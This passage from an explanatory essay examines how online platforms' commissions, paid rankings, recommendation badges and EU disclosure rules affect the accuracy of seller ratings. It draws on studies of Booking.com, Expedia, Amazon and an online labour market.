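A dominant platform can also raise its commission, which gives it a reason to be stricter. High commissions leave honest sellers so little profit that they survive only if cheats rarely pass as good. The same three systems differ in how much commission they can support.

| Honest sellers and cheats labelled Good | Highest commission honest sellers can survive | Platform's profit just below it |
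|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (free) | $55 | $42 |
| 80% and 40% | $70 | $53 |
| 80% and 50% | $60 | $49 |

At a fixed commission of $45, the strict system was the least profitable of the three for the platform, but it is the most profitable when the platform can set the commission itself. In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's simulations, the most profitable commission was typically more than 80% of an honest seller's gain, and f often fell below its starting value. Buyers benefit from the better ratings, but the higher commission leaves sellers with less. At a commission of $70, an honest seller keeps $15 of an $85 gain.

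Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin report the same three results in the later version of the paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They state the third more generally there, saying that higher fees go together with stronger incentives to keep ratings accurate. Few real platforms could charge 80% of a seller's gain, because sellers would move to a rival site or open their own. Competition that keeps commissions low may therefore weaken this reason for accuracy.

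### Buyers who don't come back

Each buyer in the model visits once, so a platform that lets a cheat through loses nothing when the cheated buyer never returns. Real platforms depend on repeat purchases, and eBay's buyers, especially new ones, were less likely to return to the site after buying from a poor seller. Suppose a satisfied buyer would make twenty more purchases at the same commission. Letting a cheat through earns the platform one commission now, but it loses more than that on average if the experience raises the buyer's chance of leaving by more than one in twenty.

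Where buyers choose from a list, as on Airbnb or Amazon, a buyer put off by a bad rating usually picks another seller, and the platform still earns a commission. Hiding bad ratings may therefore earn the platform little extra commission unless the bad seller charges more or pays a higher commission rate.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also leave out rival platforms and ratings that build up over time. Cheated buyers could move to a rival, which should push a platform towards accuracy even as competition lowers its commission. In the model, the platform draws a fresh label for each seller in every period, so a cheating seller with fifty past victims is as likely to get a good label as one with none. On a real site complaints accumulate, and the platform would have to keep hiding them.

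Evidence from Amazon suggests that inaccurate ratings hurt the platform itself. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, fitted a model of demand in which shoppers judge quality from reviews and how much they trust them. In their simulations, fake reviews moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, left shoppers worse off and ultimately harmed Amazon. Most of the shoppers' loss came from believing false reviews and buying worse products. Distrust also led shoppers to make mistakes, but it made sellers compete harder on price, which largely offset the harm from those mistakes.

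Gandhi and colleagues estimate that fake reviews do harm, but they still find limits to a platform's incentive to police them. Both can be true because a platform weighs only its own loss against the cost of enforcement, and much of the damage falls on shoppers and honest sellers.

A platform can also make its ratings less informative by trying to collect more of them. *Harvesting Ratings* analyses sellers who use low prices to gather good ratings. This makes ratings so uninformative that buyers hesitate to try even well-rated newcomers, which keeps some high-quality sellers out. Many platforms have made rating easier, as Amazon did when it replaced compulsory written reviews with a one-click score. A platform that measures its success by the number of ratings may not notice that they have become less informative.

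### Paying for a better position

Platforms can leave the ratings alone and sell visibility instead, as hotel booking sites openly do. *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* (Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, 2018) reports that Booking.com and Expedia charged hotels a basic commission of about 10% to 15%. Hotels could pay more for a better position, in some cases another 10 to 15 percentage points. One such scheme was Booking.com's Preferred Partner Program, which 42% of the hotels in the study had joined at some point.

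Hunold and colleagues collected hotel search results for 250 cities, mostly in Europe, between July 2016 and January 2017. They reasoned that a booking site ranking hotels purely for guests' benefit would consider each hotel's quality and its price on that site, while a site maximising its own income would also consider the commission and the chance that a guest books there instead of on the hotel's own website.

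On Booking.com, the same hotel ranked about 75 places higher when it was a Preferred Partner than when it was not, on lists where the average position was 108. Hotels with better guest scores also ranked higher on both sites, but by estimates for the top of Booking.com's list, Preferred Partner status was worth as much as 13 points on the ten-point guest scale. A hotel rated 6 that paid the extra commission would tend to rank above an otherwise similar hotel rated 10 that did not. The payment may not explain the whole gap, because the programme offered hotels other benefits and hotels may have joined while improving in ways the data do not record.

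Both sites also ranked a hotel slightly lower when it was cheaper elsewhere. A hotel whose own website was about 10% cheaper dropped roughly one place on Booking.com and three or four on Expedia. Hunold and colleagues can't say whether the sites did this on purpose, because a cheaper price elsewhere means fewer bookings through the site, and a ranking based on expected income would move the hotel down automatically.

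Selling positions weakens the incentive for good service because a hotel that can buy its way up the list has less need to earn its place, and because the extra commission reduces the profit that a good reputation protects. If a provider in Smit and Santos's thin-margin market gives up a tenth of its revenue for visibility, revenue per job falls from 1.2 to 1.08 while careful work still costs 1. To be worthwhile, high effort then has to bring in 13.5 times as many jobs as low effort, up from six times. For Tadelis's seller, the ratio rises only from 1.5 to about 1.6. Most hotels are probably closer to the second case, because cleaning a room takes up a small part of the price.

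Guests could undo some of this by sorting the list themselves, but Hunold and colleagues cite a finding that only 34% of users on one travel site sorted or filtered the results.

### Badges and recommendations

A platform's own recommendation can shift business to a provider, as a paid position does. In *Steering in Online Markets* (2019), Barach, Golden and Horton report two experiments on a large online labour market, where Golden and Horton had worked and still held a financial interest. The platform scored each applicant for a job on experience, fit and the wage they asked for. In the first experiment, which covered 36,264 job posts, half of the employers saw a "money-back guarantee" badge on applicants who scored above a cutoff. Under the guarantee, the platform refunded an employer's first two weeks of spending if the work disappointed them.

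The guarantee changed whom employers hired but did not lead to more hiring. Employers hired somebody for about 36% of posts with or without it, though those looking for the most expert freelancers may have hired a little more often with it. Among the highest-scoring applicants, the badge raised the chance of getting the job by about a fifth.

The second experiment compared the guarantee with a badge showing only that the platform recommended the freelancer. The recommendation worked just as well, so employers had valued the platform's opinion, not the refund. Barach and colleagues estimate that a freelancer with the badge could ask for about 16% more and remain equally attractive. The platform then dropped the guarantee and kept the recommendations.

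The platform could have earned more by recommending expensive freelancers, since it took a percentage of wages, but it did not do so here. Asking for a higher wage lowered an applicant's score on average, and employers who saw the badges did not spend more in total. However, the experiments also show that a trusted platform could easily steer users for its own benefit, because a recommendation costs it nothing and employers followed one without knowing how the platform had chosen. Barach and colleagues argue that such advice works only while users think the platform knows which freelancers are good and has no motive of its own for recommending them. Their experiments did not test how quickly users would notice if either stopped being true.

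A badge based on good work gives providers a modest reward. A 20% increase in jobs would not persuade Tadelis's seller, who needs a 50% increase, although the higher wage adds to the incentive.

### Rules on disclosure

Booking.com promised European competition authorities in 2015 that its ranking would not directly depend on whether a hotel complied with its price parity terms, which stop hotels from charging less elsewhere. The promise did not rule out an indirect effect through expected bookings, which is one explanation for what Hunold and colleagues found a year later.

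The European Union has since made disclosure a legal duty. From July 2020 platforms had to tell the businesses that sell through them the main factors that determine rankings and how payment can influence them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing that regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same matter. Separately, EU consumer law has since May 2022 required sites to tell shoppers the main factors behind search results and to disclose any payment for a higher place, including extra commission that specifically buys a better position. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms, has also barred Booking.com from imposing price parity clauses since November 2024. The hotel data are older than all of these rules, so they can't show whether the rules changed the rankings.

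Guests can learn from disclosure whether a hotel paid for its position, but they learn much less about how far the payment moved the hotel, because platforms need not publish their formulas. None of these rules requires a platform to report how many of its badly behaved sellers have good ratings, even though that number determines whether honest sellers can compete with them.
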